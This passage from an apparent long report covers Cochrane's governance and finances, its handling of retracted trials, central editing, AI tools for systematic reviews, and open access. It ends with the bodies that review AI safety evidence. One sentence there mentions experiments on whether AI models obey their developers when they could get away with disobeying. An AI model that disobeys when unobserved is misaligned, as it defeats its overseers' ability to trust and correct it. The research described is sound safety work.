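In July, Snyder and colleagues asked Cochrane's editorial board to consider an editorial response, a correction to the press materials or a commissioned reply. They did not ask Cochrane to withdraw the review. Cochrane could have corrected its own press release, *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* (2026), without the authors' consent. In it, the review's senior author, Edo Richard, a neurologist who sees Alzheimer's patients every week, says he wishes he had an effective treatment to offer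 them. He argues that removing amyloid does not correlate with benefit.

Rupa Sarkar became Editor in Chief just over three weeks before the review came out, according to Cochrane (2026). In a Cochrane editorial published on August 27, she listed Alzheimer's drugs among treatments that were widely accepted before reviewers showed how little they helped. She wrote that Cochrane's job is to give the "unwelcome message". She defended her authors publicly, as the mask review's authors had wanted Soares-Weiser to do, but she did not discuss the pooling. Cochrane's summary of the review doesn't mention the dispute.

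### Retracted and untrustworthy trials

In all three disputes, people disagreed about how to interpret real trials. Sometimes a trial itself turns out to be fraudulent or badly wrong, and the journal retracts the paper. Cochrane has long told authors to exclude retracted studies when writing a review, but until recently it had no routine way of catching studies that journals retracted after the review was finished.

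In June 2026, Cochrane introduced a system for flagging reviews that include retracted trials. Staff check the trials in Cochrane's reviews against a public database of retractions and add an editorial note to each affected review. The review's authors then assess how much the retracted trials matter, and the editors decide whether to update the note or retract the review. Just under 1% of the 9,500 reviews include retracted papers in their analyses, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*.

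Cochrane set no threshold for how much of a review's data can come from a retracted study before the review should be retracted too. Some of the people it consulted thought 15% was enough, others wanted more than half, and some would almost never retract a review for this reason alone. Deciding case by case is sensible, since a small trial can sometimes change a review's result, but it leaves the editors a lot of discretion.

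Cochrane tested the system on two fertility reviews. In December 2023 an outside screening tool flagged four retracted papers in a review of antioxidants, and Cochrane added a note a year later. Journals have now retracted seven of the studies in that review and expressed concern about two more. According to a March 2026 note, the authors will remove all nine from the analyses at the next update. In the other review, on drugs for women with polycystic ovary syndrome, the authors found that dropping four retracted studies would not change the overall findings.

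Authors who remove a retracted study from a review must also redo the analysis and the certainty ratings, and some have not wanted to. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* describes a review on preventing falls whose authors kept a retracted study after a referee had warned them about it. They replied that the study was not central to their conclusions, but they had not rerun the analysis without it.

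Retraction is also slow. Journals take a median of 22.1 months to publish a first correction after someone raises a concern, according to an estimate cited in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Cochrane has therefore had a policy since 2021 on "problematic" studies, which no journal has retracted but which review authors have serious reasons to distrust. It now recommends INSPECT-SR, a tool for checking whether a trial is trustworthy before including it in a review.

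The Pregnancy and Childbirth Group had already developed its own screening tool to check whether a trial's governance and the patients' characteristics at the start look trustworthy, whether the researchers could have run the study as described, and whether the results are plausible. Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023), in *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, say that using the tool had a clinically important effect on several of the group's reviews. They then applied it to 374 trials in 18 published reviews on nutrition during and after pregnancy.

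If a published review contains a suspect trial that nobody has retracted, Cochrane advises people to report the trial to the journal and encourages the review's authors to update the whole review. Going through the journal can take years, and updates depend on volunteers, who neglect updating more often than any other part of their work.

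## 2021 to 2026: the end of the UK grant and the move to central editing

The volunteers who write and update Cochrane's reviews have always needed paid staff to guide them. In Britain the NIHR paid for many of those staff through its grants to the UK Review Groups. In August 2021 the groups learned that the grants would end.

The Department of Health and Social Care, which finances the NIHR, had decided to stop all payments at a break point in the contract, in March 2023. In a notice that December, Cochrane thanked both bodies for years of stable funding and for the long warning, but gave no reason for the decision. Kleijnen and colleagues had advised the NIHR in 2017 to keep funding the groups. They had also complained of slow editing and of reviews that were little use to the NHS, and the department may have shared those complaints. Nothing in the notice suggests that ministers disliked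 any review's conclusions.

Cochrane had 52 Review Groups according to its trustees' report for 2022, and 30 according to its report for 2023. Some of the other 22 may have merged, but others closed, including EPOC, which reviewed ways of organising health care. Over the same year, the trustees' estimate of how much the groups together raise each year fell from about £18 million to between £10 million and £15 million. Both estimates are rough, but the drop is consistent with losing a grant worth about £6 million a year.

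The Oxford centre that Iain Chalmers had opened in 1992, by then called Cochrane UK, had its own NIHR contract, which ran until March 2024. Cochrane announced that it would look for another funder and host, but the centre closed when the contract ended. Its blog, Evidently Cochrane, also closed, after 11 years and almost 700 posts. The charity's own staff took over the centre's work of tracking which guidelines used Cochrane's reviews.

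### Separating writing from judging

In *Producing Cochrane systematic reviews*, a 2017 study, several people who worked on the reviews suggested centralising some steps, especially the search for trials. At the time, a Review Group helped authors write a review, and its editors then decided whether to publish it. In February 2022 the Governing Board went much further than the 2017 suggestions and approved a plan that gave these two jobs to different people. Cochrane did not try to rebuild the old groups with new money.

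Cochrane planned to move much of the writing to Evidence Synthesis Units, where experienced reviewers would work on questions from funders in their region. It told contributors that it would begin with two units and eventually wanted ten, spread across richer and poorer countries. It launched five in 2024, after receiving proposals from ten countries.

Cochrane added Thematic Groups to its original plan after a series of workshops in which contributors said that volunteers usually join because of a particular subject. A heart specialist has little reason to join a unit that might review dental care or malaria, but might well join a group on heart disease and stroke. Several former Review Groups combined to form the early Thematic Groups, which write reviews and find specialists for the units.

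The Central Editorial Service judges manuscripts from all these groups and from independent teams. It does not help anyone write a proposal or manuscript or respond to referees, because Cochrane wants its editors to have no part in the work they judge. At least two specialists referee each protocol, and one of them must be someone Cochrane did not recommend. Other referees check the search and the methods, and patients or members of the public also comment. Authors can appeal the rejection of a manuscript but can't submit a revised version. For reviews of diagnostic tests, the service still shares editorial decisions with a specialist team.

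### The case for central editing

An editor who has spent two years helping a team draft a review will find it hard to tell them it isn't good enough. Tricco and colleagues had found very few outright rejections. The board's chairs, Catherine Marshall and Tracey Howe, told the Review Groups that separating the job of helping authors from the job of judging their work would strengthen editorial independence. Because a group's staff would no longer judge the reviews they helped with, Cochrane could also name them as authors when they had done enough of the work.

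The chairs also expected authors to get more consistent treatment. Waiting times and standards had varied a lot between Review Groups. Potential funders found it hard to understand an organisation with 52 groups, each with its own subject and way of choosing topics.

The new design deals with editors being too close to their authors, but does less to protect against outside pressure. One office under one Editor in Chief, paid for by the charity, now handles decisions that used to be spread across dozens of institutions. Spending on producing reviews and developing methods rose from £2.1 million in 2023 to £2.6 million in 2024, and the treasurer listed editorial costs among four financial challenges at Cochrane's annual meeting in 2025. A sharp fall in income from the Library would affect every author, whereas the loss of one grant used to affect only the groups it funded.

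### Lost specialists and a partial retreat

Cochrane admitted that units covering every subject might lack people who knew any one subject well. It relied on the Thematic Groups to prevent this, but seven groups could not cover everything that the earlier 52 had, and Cochrane did not add five more until September 2024. Authors whose subject group had closed also lost the practical help of an editor who knew the trials. Cochrane could offer them only limited help instead: online training, a monthly web clinic and an email address.

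Cochrane had promised from the start not to disturb groups that still had funding, but it had also proposed to move gradually away from them, which gave their staff little reason to plan ahead. About 18 months into the change, Karla Soares-Weiser, then Editor in Chief, told the funded groups that they would remain a vital part of the network. Cochrane acknowledged that the work was "richer and more complex" than the original plan. Keeping the groups was sensible, since they bring in specialists and reviews at little cost to the charity.

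Hilda Bastian raised a different objection. She wrote that with so many groups gone and a small team doing the editing, reviews were presumably going out of date faster than before. She gave no figures, but we can check part of her argument against Cochrane's output.

### Fewer reviews, then a small recovery

The 2025 figures come from Cochrane's author newsletter, *Welcome to the Author Digest, January 2026* (2026), and the others come from the trustees' reports. A dash means the reports give no figure.

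| Year | Submissions to the Central Editorial Service | Final decisions | Reviews and updates published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 507 |
| 2022 | – | – | 195 or 343 |
| 2023 | 645 | – | 410 |
| 2024 | 468 | 451 | 280 |
| 2025 | 532 | 501 | 295 |

Cochrane gave the lower figure for 2022 in that year's report and the higher one a year later, without explaining the difference. Output in 2023 was more than double the lower figure and a fifth above the higher one.

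Cochrane credited the rise in output in 2023 to the successful transfer of editing to the centre. When output fell by almost a third in 2024, Cochrane mainly blamed the workload from the same transfer. The second explanation is more convincing. The central service became fully operational only during 2023, and in 2024 it was still dealing with many of the manuscripts it had received the year before, so Review Groups must have edited a good part of what came out in 2023.

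The number of submissions that year, 645, was also unusual. Cochrane told authors that the closure of the UK groups had brought in many manuscripts, so the drop to 468 in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that volunteers were losing interest. Submissions rose to 532 in 2025.

The loss of the NIHR grant could explain the whole fall in output since 2021, even if the redesign had no effect. Groups with NIHR money produced 47% of new and updated reviews between 2007 and 2011. If they still produced that share in 2021, and all of it was lost, the total would have fallen from 507 to about 269. Cochrane published slightly more than that, with 280 in 2024 and 295 in 2025. This is only a rough check, because the 47% figure is old and some authors from closed groups will have submitted elsewhere. But it suggests that the new bodies had replaced little of what the UK groups used to produce, and that central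 editing had not reduced output much further.

The figures for updates support Bastian's worry. Of the 295 publications in 2025, only 105 were updates. The Library contains about 9,500 reviews, so updating each of them once would take about 90 years at that pace. Many don't need updating, because the question is settled or nobody has run another trial. Still, authors had updated most of Cochrane's early reviews within four years. The decline in updating began long before 2021, so central editing didn't cause it, but hasn't reversed it. Cochrane also published only 190 new reviews in 2025, compared with about 330 a year in the early 2000s.

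### What the faster times measure

The central service has become much quicker. According to the January newsletter, the median time to a first decision fell from 23.3 weeks in 2024 to 16.4 weeks in 2025, and the time from acceptance to proofreading fell by more than half, to 30 days. In her August 2026 editorial, Rupa Sarkar, the current Editor in Chief, reported that the median time from submission to publication had dropped from 11.9 months in January to 8.6 months in July. Cochrane's next target is six months.

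This is an improvement for authors who have a manuscript in the queue, but comparing the new system with the old one is harder. Kleijnen and colleagues found that in more than half of the Review Groups the typical review had spent over a year with the editors, who were often still helping the authors improve it. Any such help now comes before submission, and Cochrane tells authors to meet all its requirements before they submit. The measured time therefore starts at a later stage, and it also leaves out the research and writing, which are most of the work.

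A few slow manuscripts can also shift a monthly median, because Cochrane published only 427 protocols, reviews and updates in 2025, or about 36 a month. Sarkar does not say in her editorial whether her figures include protocols, which are much shorter than reviews and should be quicker to edit. The backlog also affects the median for published work, which rises while editors are clearing their oldest manuscripts and falls afterwards.

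The size of the queue shows how hard the six-month target will be. When a queue is fairly steady,

$$\text{average time in the queue} = \frac{\text{manuscripts in the queue}}{\text{manuscripts finished per year}}$$

If the service finishes 500 manuscripts a year and each takes 8.6 months on average, it has about 358 in progress at any time. To cut the average to six months at the same pace, it would have to reduce that number to 250 by finishing about 108 more manuscripts than it receives. In 2025 it received 532 and made final decisions on 501. Unless authors withdrew some, the number of undecided manuscripts grew that year, even though first decisions got faster.

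Cochrane can also shorten the queue by accepting fewer and shorter submissions. It accepted only 255 of the 539 proposals it received in 2025. It has also introduced a yearly cut-off date for submissions to manage its end-of-year workload, according to Cochrane's *Welcome to the Author Digest, August 2025* (2025). Since July 1, 2026, it has refused reviews of more than 12,000 words and protocols of more than 6,000. The word limits are a good idea, given how long some Cochrane reviews had become. They came too late to explain the faster times up to July, but they should reduce the times after that. Cochrane could have introduced them under the old system too.

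The acceptance rate for protocols also rose by 38%, to 79%, according to Cochrane's *Welcome to the Author Digest, September 2025* (2025). Cochrane's figures don't show why. Authors may be submitting better protocols, Cochrane may be stopping weak ones at the proposal stage, or editors may have become more lenient.

None of this tests the main argument for the new design, which was about independence and consistency. A test would require outside methodologists to judge whether the reviews' conclusions follow from the evidence, without knowing which reviews came from before the change and which from after. Olsen and colleagues did something similar with reviews from 1998, but without a comparison group.

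### AI tools in making reviews

Much of the work in a review is repetitive, such as sorting through thousands of titles and copying out numbers. Cochrane had already passed some of the sorting to volunteers through a website called Cochrane Crowd, where more than 32,000 people had made 8.8 million classifications of research by the end of 2023. AI could now do this kind of work far faster, and Cochrane's contributors want to use it. When Cochrane (2025) asked 526 people to choose three priorities, AI and digital tools came top with 201 votes.

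That year Cochrane and three other organisations that work on systematic reviews, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, published a joint statement endorsing the Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. Open Pharma's *Weekly digest* summarises the main demands as transparency and human oversight. Review teams have to report which AI tools they used and for what, and people remain responsible for the result.

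It is easier to require oversight than to make it effective. If a tool discards a relevant trial and nobody checks what it discarded, the person supervising it will never know. Reviewers therefore need to know how often a tool makes mistakes like this. According to Knowledgespeak's account of Cochrane's plans, many of the existing tests come from the companies or researchers who developed the tools. After three decades of reading drug companies' trials, Cochrane has good reason to distrust developers' tests of their own products.

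Cochrane has therefore set up its own test, led by Gerald Gartlehner, one of the four trustees who resigned over the expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche. The protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), borrows its design from the trials that tested many COVID-19 drugs at once. Several tools share one control group, the ordinary process with no AI. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly at an interim analysis and add a new one without starting again. This suits AI well, because a two-year study of one fixed version of a tool would probably produce results about a version nobody used any more.

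The study will run as part of about 15 updates of real Cochrane reviews. According to Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, the team has chosen two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and has five more in reserve. The abstract of the preprint, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, lists three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, screening full articles, and extracting data. For each task, the researchers will measure how accurate the results are, how much time people spend, whether a tool gives the same answer when it repeats the task, and how easy it is to use.

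They also plan to measure how much the errors change a review's findings, which Gartlehner says nobody has done before. The corticosteroid trials in Cochrane's logo show why this matters. Suppose a tool had missed one of the seven. Its sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that it finds, would be 86% whichever trial it missed. But the effect on the review would depend a great deal on the trial:

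| Trial missed | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Block | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.78 |
| Auckland | 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.83 |

Removing the small Block trial hardly changes the result, but removing the Auckland trial takes away more than half of the review's statistical weight and makes the interval much wider. The conclusion holds in both cases, but it might not in a review with a less clear result.

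The researchers had to decide how good a tool must be, because reviewers had never agreed on a standard. They based some of their thresholds on a survey of what people in the field expect, and took advice from specialists. This is a reasonable start, but people's expectations are not evidence that a given error rate is safe. The number of reviews is also a limitation, because an update may find only a few new trials, so even 15 updates could leave a lot of uncertainty about how many trials a tool misses.

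The published protocol contains no results, but authors are already using some AI. Cochrane's *Welcome to the Author Digest, May 2026* (2026) announced that Covidence, a program for managing reviews, could now suggest entries for the forms on which authors record their data. For now, it suggests only details that identify a study, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Starting with these details is sensible until results are available, because errors in them are easy to spot and unlikely to change a review's conclusion.

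### A new UK centre, and contributors who feel shut out

Britain may soon have a Cochrane centre again. In April 2026 Jan Clarkson and Anne Marie Glenny, of the Cochrane Oral Health Group, presented the Governing Board with a plan for one at the University of Manchester, according to Cochrane's *Governing Board update April 2026* (2026). The idea came from a meeting of Cochrane's leaders in Lisbon the previous October, where they agreed that the UK needed more capacity to produce reviews. As a Geographic Group, the centre would mainly train people and promote the evidence. That could bring in new authors, but it would not replace the closed Review Groups, and the update does not name a funder.

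The distance between Cochrane's central team and its contributors is also a problem outside Britain. In the 2025 survey, 41% of respondents disagreed that they knew what support the central team offered and how to get it. 40% said the same about support from Cochrane's groups, so central editing can't be the only reason. People who had already stopped working with Cochrane probably didn't answer. Membership fell from 13,883 to 10,825 during 2023, the year the UK grants ended. The trustees gave no reason for the drop, and the number of registered supporters, who have a looser tie to Cochrane than members, rose over the same period.

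Contributors also lost their formal route to the board in 2023. That September, the board and the elected Council agreed to close the Council at the end of the year and look for better ways to consult people.

Sarkar acknowledged in her August 2026 editorial that some contributors feel they are "on the outside looking in". She wrote that she hears this when people talk about centralisation and about decisions they find opaque. She promised to design procedures with contributors and to be open about how the centre makes decisions.

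## 2002 to 2026: income from library licences, open access and the effect of AI

Editors employed by the charity have replaced those funded by British grants, and the charity gets most of its income from sales of the Cochrane Library. Governments began buying national licences in 2002, and Wiley, a commercial academic publisher, took over publication a year later. Cochrane has sold access to its reviews since then, although it would like everyone to be able to read them for free.

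### How the money reaches the charity

Wiley sells licences to governments and to institutions such as universities. According to Cochrane's accounts, these sales came to £11.73 million in 2024. Wiley paid Cochrane 60% of that (£7.05 million) in royalties, the same share as in 2023, and kept the other £4.7 million.

| Source of the charity's income | 2023 (£ thousand) | 2024 (£ thousand) | Share in 2024 |
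|---|---|---|---|
| Library royalties | 6,973 | 7,045 | 67% |
| Events | 675 | 1,199 | 11% |
| Other publications | 655 | 653 | 6% |
| RevMan, online courses and other products | 505 | 559 | 5% |
| Reviews commissioned by clients | 460 | 514 | 5% |
| Bank interest and other income | 402 | 399 | 4% |
| Trusts and grants | 73 | 151 | 1% |
| Total | 9,743 | 10,520 | |

Cochrane depends on the Library more than the 67% figure suggests. Events were the next largest source of income in 2024, but they cost £1.27 million, slightly more than they brought in. Without them, the Library's share of income is 76%.

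Cochrane has also tried to raise money elsewhere. It hired a head of fundraising in August 2023 and planned to meet Bloomberg Philanthropies that November, according to Cochrane's *Governing Board Meeting 6 December 2023* (2023). In 2024 it received £151,000 from trusts and grants and spent £204,000 on fundraising, but one year is too short to judge a fundraising team because large donors take time to persuade. RevMan, a program Cochrane began selling to outsiders in early 2023, has done better. Its sales had reached £103,000 by October, against a first-year target of £50,000. Subscriptions grew by another 69% in 2024, but all the products in that row of the table together still bring in a twelfth as much as the Library.

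Spending rose by 13% in 2024, mostly on staff. About £254,000 of the increase went on expanding the Central Editorial Service, partly to clear the backlog left by the loss of the UK grant. The year ended with a deficit of £128,000, after a surplus of £330,000 in 2023. The deficit was about 1% of income, and exchange rates caused over a third of it, so it isn't worrying by itself. The slow growth of royalties matters more, because they rose by 1% in 2024 while the staff pay award was 4%, and a charity that pays people to edit can't sustain that gap for many years.

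In November 2025 the chair of the Governing Board, Susan Phillips, told members that balancing the 2026 budget was one of the year's main achievements. The board reviewed draft accounts for 2025 in April 2026.

### Work that never reaches the accounts

The groups' own £10 million to £15 million a year is about as much as the charity's whole income, or somewhat more. Cochrane's trustees say the authors' unpaid time would cost tens of millions of pounds a year at commercial rates. If that means at least £20 million, the charity's budget is at most about a quarter of the real cost of the reviews.

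A government can pay for the same review several times, through an author's university salary, a grant to the group that helped, and a national licence. This is a fair complaint against selling access. But the licence is the only one of these payments that supports the central editors, and it also helps protect Cochrane's independence. A country buys the entire Library, so a health minister who disliked one review could punish Cochrane only by cancelling the licence, which would take all the other reviews away from the country's doctors. Someone who sponsors a single review can threaten to withdraw funding for that review alone.

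The accounts give the royalties as one figure, so readers can't tell whether two or three large countries provide most of the money. If they do, losing one country's money could harm Cochrane as much as losing a grant.

### How long the reserves would last

At the end of 2024 the charity had £9.8 million in reserves. Of this, £4.83 million was free for any use, enough for five and a half months of spending. The trustees want to keep at least £2.6 million of this free money, which leaves £2.23 million above that minimum. They have also set aside £3 million as a "continuity fund" for the move to open access.

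Suppose royalties fell by a quarter and nothing else changed. Starting from a balanced budget, the charity would lose about £1.76 million a year:

$$\text{years covered} = \frac{\text{reserves available}}{\text{share of royalties lost} \times \text{£}7.045\text{ million}} = \frac{2.233}{0.25 \times 7.045} \approx 1.27$$

So the money above the floor would last about 15 months. Adding the continuity fund raises the top of the fraction to £5.233 million, which lasts just under three years. The same calculation for other falls gives:

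| Fall in royalties | Income lost per year | Reserves above the floor last | With the continuity fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.70 million | 38 months | 89 months |
| 25% | £1.76 million | 15 months | 36 months |
| 50% | £3.52 million | 8 months | 18 months |

If the charity also ran the 2024 deficit every year, the figures for a 25% fall would be 14 and 33 months. A separate fund for strategic projects, which had £1.7 million not assigned to any project, could add nearly another year.

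In practice the trustees would start cutting costs long before the money ran out. But £1.76 million is about a third of what the charity spends on its employees. Some of them are the editors who get the reviews published, and cutting their jobs would leave Wiley with less to sell.

The trustees created the continuity fund to carry Cochrane through a fall in income after it makes its reviews free. No donor attached conditions to the money, so the trustees could redirect it, but then Cochrane would have nothing left to cover the move to free reviews that it has been promising.

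### The promise of open access

Cochrane's earlier strategy promised to make every review open access (free for anyone to read) "by 2025 at the latest" and without charging authors. Many journals replace subscriptions with a fee that the author or the author's funder pays. That suits a researcher whose grant covers publication fees, but Cochrane would be charging volunteers to publish their unpaid work.

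Funders were unlikely to pay instead. In late 2023 the chief executive, Catherine Spencer, reported that cOAlition S, a group of research funders that pushes for open access, had confirmed that reviews were not its focus. Some funders therefore did not require open access to them. Cochrane was considering a model it called "Open Plus", in which the reviews would be free and customers would pay for better search, richer data and other tools, which Cochrane would have had to build first.

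At an extra meeting on January 9, 2024, the board decided to work with Wiley on a proposed route to open access, according to Cochrane's *Governing Board meeting minutes* (2024). The published plan relies on persuading more countries to buy national licences. Cochrane says that 14 countries have them, and that it aims to open the Library to a whole region once a "critical mass" of countries there subscribes.

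Much of the Cochrane Library is already free to read. Readers in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries pay nothing, and with the national licences this gives over 3 billion people immediate access. Everyone else can read the plain-language summaries at once and the full reviews after 12 months. Protocols and editorials have been free since 2025. Cochrane's *Managing gold open access* also describes a way to make a review free immediately when the author's funder requires it, as the US National Institutes of Health has done since July 2025.

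But the 2025 deadline has passed, and someone without a licence still has to wait a year for a new review. Contributors seem to care more about some other things. In Cochrane's 2025 survey, the *Listening exercise report*, a sustainable path to open access got 128 votes, compared with 201 for AI and digital tools, which came first.

Under the 12-month rule, buyers pay for access to about 3% of the Library's 9,500 reviews at any time, based on the 2025 rate of 295 reviews and updates a year. They also get tools for searching the collection, but if we attribute all of the 2024 sales to that year's 280 publications, each earned about £42,000.

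### Keeping Wiley and the governments

The trustees name two main risks to Cochrane's publishing income. One is the long-term effect of open access. The other is that Wiley could end the contract early if Cochrane can't keep up "a strong and steady pipeline" of reviews. The loss of the UK grant could therefore do its greatest damage indirectly, by leaving Cochrane with too few new reviews to keep the contract.

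So far the drop in output hasn't reduced sales, which rose by 1% in 2024. Customers may not mind the drop, or they may have multi-year contracts and not yet have had the chance to object. The accounts don't show which explanation is right.

Wiley has a reason to care how many reviews appear, but no obvious reason to care whether a review finds that a drug works, because it doesn't make the treatments under review. An editor who rejects a weak manuscript makes the Library more reliable but the publisher slightly harder to satisfy. This puts pressure on editorial independence that rules about drug company money can't remove, though there is no evidence that it has changed a decision.

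National licences have a different weakness. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Cochrane opens the Library to a whole region if eight of its countries pay, and ten sign up. Any two could then stop paying without anyone losing access, which gives every finance ministry a reason to stop. Once only eight are left, a budget cut in any one of them could bring back the paywall for the whole region. Long contracts that the countries sign together would help, though ministers might be reluctant to commit their successors.

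Even an existing licence needs defending, because a government saves money as soon as it cancels, while the harm from doctors reading new reviews a year late is almost impossible to see. *Why we need access to the Cochrane library* (Jordan, 2025) argued that keeping New Zealand's national licence would be a "low-cost, high-impact decision" and that health evidence should not be available only through institutions. Vanessa Jordan is an epidemiologist at the University of Auckland and one of Cochrane's trustees, so she has an interest in the outcome, but her point about fairness is sound. Without a national licence, a university hospital can buy its own access, but a patient or a rural midwife probably can't.

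### Why the treasurer put AI first

At the annual meeting in November 2025, the treasurer, Nigel Jones, listed "Impact of AI" first among four financial challenges. The others were finding other sources of income, editorial costs and a sustainable cost base. His slides do not give his reasons, but AI could plausibly reduce what people will pay for the Library.

A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment may get an answer based on a Cochrane review without ever opening the review. Librarians often compare the price of a subscription with how much people use it. The Library's reviews had 15.3 million full-text views in 2024, so sales came to about 77p per view. If half of those readers switched to chatbots and the price stayed the same, each view would cost £1.53. The actual cost per view for paying customers is higher, because the 15.3 million includes views by people who read for free.

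AI also makes it cheaper for other people to produce reviews. A typical Cochrane review has taken about two years from protocol to publication. If a competitor can do something similar in a few weeks, Cochrane has to show that its version is worth waiting for. The trustees already list a loss of relevance among their main risks if Cochrane doesn't get faster. AI could also make Cochrane's trusted name more valuable by producing many quick and careless reviews, but only if buyers can tell the difference and will pay for it.

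The threat to Open Plus may be the most serious. Under the plan, Cochrane hoped to give away the text and charge for help with finding and using it, which chatbots now offer. Open access also makes the text easier to copy. Cochrane publishes its free protocols under a licence that lets anyone, including a company building a rival product, reuse them with credit. If Cochrane published all its reviews under that licence, more people would benefit, but it would have less to sell.

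AI companies and others could become customers instead. Cochrane's *Data and tools* promotes the data from its reviews as "AI-ready assets". The data include the results of each trial and the review authors' judgements about bias, in formats that computers can process easily. Skilled people took a long time to make these judgements, and a developer would struggle to reproduce them. The 2024 accounts do not show income from data separately, so it was probably small.

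Cochrane's accounts up to 2024 show no sign of a fall in income caused by AI. Library income grew by 2% in 2023, according to Cochrane's *2023 trustees annual report*, and by 1% in 2024. But AI has improved a great deal since then, and licences take time to come up for renewal, so these figures give little assurance that income will hold up.

### New leaders and "Cochrane 2.0"

The people in charge of dealing with all this have changed repeatedly. Mark Wilson, the chief executive during the Gøtzsche dispute, left in 2021.

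| Post | Holders |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Catherine Spencer, 2022 to March 2025; Karla Soares-Weiser since then, at first as acting chief executive |
| Editor in Chief | Soares-Weiser, 2019 to March 2025; Toby Lasserson (acting); Rupa Sarkar since March 2026 |
| Chair of the board | Catherine Marshall and Tracey Howe, to September 2023; Jordi Pardo Pardo (interim), to July 2024; Susan Phillips since then |
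| Treasurer | Karen Kelly, to December 2024; Nigel Jones since then |

When Spencer stepped down, Cochrane credited her with leading it through "transformational change". Her successor had run the Library for six years and had been acting chief executive for part of 2021. Both times, Cochrane gave the editor's job to Lasserson while she managed the charity. Keeping the posts separate was sensible, because the chief executive has to worry about Wiley and the Editor in Chief has to be free to turn reviews down. Sarkar came from *The Lancet Digital Health*, where she was the founding editor, so she has closely watched AI change medical research.

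Soares-Weiser presented her plans, called "Cochrane 2.0", to members in November 2025. She wants Cochrane to work faster with the help of AI, have more of its leaders in poorer countries, and draw on more sources of money. For 2026 she promised a first "AI-enabled evidence pilot", simpler procedures and stable operations. She listed independence first among the things that would not change. The direction makes sense, but Cochrane's slides leave out the hardest parts, which are who would provide the new money and how much Cochrane needs.

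The plan involves a new publishing model that will deliver "continuously updated" evidence, according to the call for papers for Cochrane's 2026 conference, in HIFA's *2026 Cochrane Colloquium*. The board had set aside £100,000 for two pilots, one of them on living evidence, or reviews that authors update as new trials appear. Living reviews would address Cochrane's oldest weakness, its out-of-date reviews. They could also give governments a better reason to keep paying, since a year's wait takes more value from a review that is always current.

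In November 2026 Cochrane appointed its first Chief Community Officer, Sylvia de Haan, who previously looked after its Geographic Groups. Contributors who feel shut out now have a senior person whose job is to listen to them, though she is an employee and does not represent them on the board.

### Whether to share the infrastructure

Cochrane is also deciding how closely to tie itself to other organisations. Talks at the Global Evidence Summit in Prague in September 2024 led to the Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative, a group of organisations planning shared tools and data for systematic reviews. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds health research, supports it. The planning ran from January to June 2025, and Soares-Weiser co-led it, according to WHO's *Karla Soares-Weiser*.

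The Collaborative's roadmap looks at how to provide "open reusable data" that anyone could put straight into a review or a briefing for a minister, according to HIFA's *Open access (31) Open access and availability of high-quality evidence (2)* (2025). The aim is to let teams spend their time checking and interpreting data that others have already extracted, instead of each finding the same trials and copying out the same numbers.

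Cochrane has more of this data than most organisations could offer, so joining fully would do a lot of good, but it would also mean giving away what Cochrane hopes to sell to make up for lost royalties. If it stays out, the others may build the system anyway. The trustees have noticed that funders increasingly prefer to support shared infrastructure, and Cochrane's grants and sales might both shrink if it kept its data to itself.

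Wellcome's money could replace some of the income that Cochrane gives up. But Cochrane would then depend on one foundation's priorities instead of on many buyers, and the loss of its UK grant showed how quickly a large funder can leave. Common data standards could also limit Cochrane's freedom to change its methods when other members disagree.

The Governing Board discussed how far to go when it met in Manchester in April 2026. According to Cochrane's account of the meeting, the board discussed both opportunities and risks, and believed any partnership must protect Cochrane's "uniqueness and independence". It agreed that contributors should be closely involved in the next steps, but did not announce how much data Cochrane would share or on what terms. The board wanted people who understood AI, business, intellectual property and publishing for the appointed seats it planned to fill that year.

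## 2023 to 2026: who reviews the evidence on AI safety, and who pays

No organisation does for AI safety what Cochrane does for health care, but several do part of the work. The International AI Safety Report and a new United Nations panel summarise research for governments. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogues risks. METR, a nonprofit, mostly tests AI systems and checks what their developers say about them.

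The evidence on AI safety includes tests of what a model can do, experiments on whether it obeys its developers when it could get away with disobeying, and investigations of accidents. Frontier developers produce much of this evidence. They also own the models, so an outsider needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

### A report that governments commissioned

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to support a shared summary of the science. The UK government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as the report's chair. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

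According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the UK government commissioned the report, and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, houses the secretariat. The arrangement is based on an agreement at a summit rather than a treaty, so a later British government could end it as easily as an earlier one ended Cochrane's grant. The British government also has a mild conflict of interest because it wants AI companies to invest in the country.

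Formally, the writers are well protected from their sponsors. Bengio and colleagues state that the experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content, so the governments on the advisory panel can comment on findings but cannot rewrite them. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, which gives ministers less reason to interfere.

Developers can also comment on the International AI Safety Report, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of its first full edition, in January 2025. People who build the models can spot technical mistakes that academics miss. But Cochrane doesn't let anyone with a direct financial interest referee a review, so its rule would have excluded these reviewers.

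Two shorter updates followed the January 2025 edition, the second in November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). This is far faster than Cochrane, whose reviews typically go nearly five years between updates, but still slow for a field in which developers release new models every few months.

### The UN panel and the MIT database

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's resolution, the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and represent only themselves. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. At most two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN.

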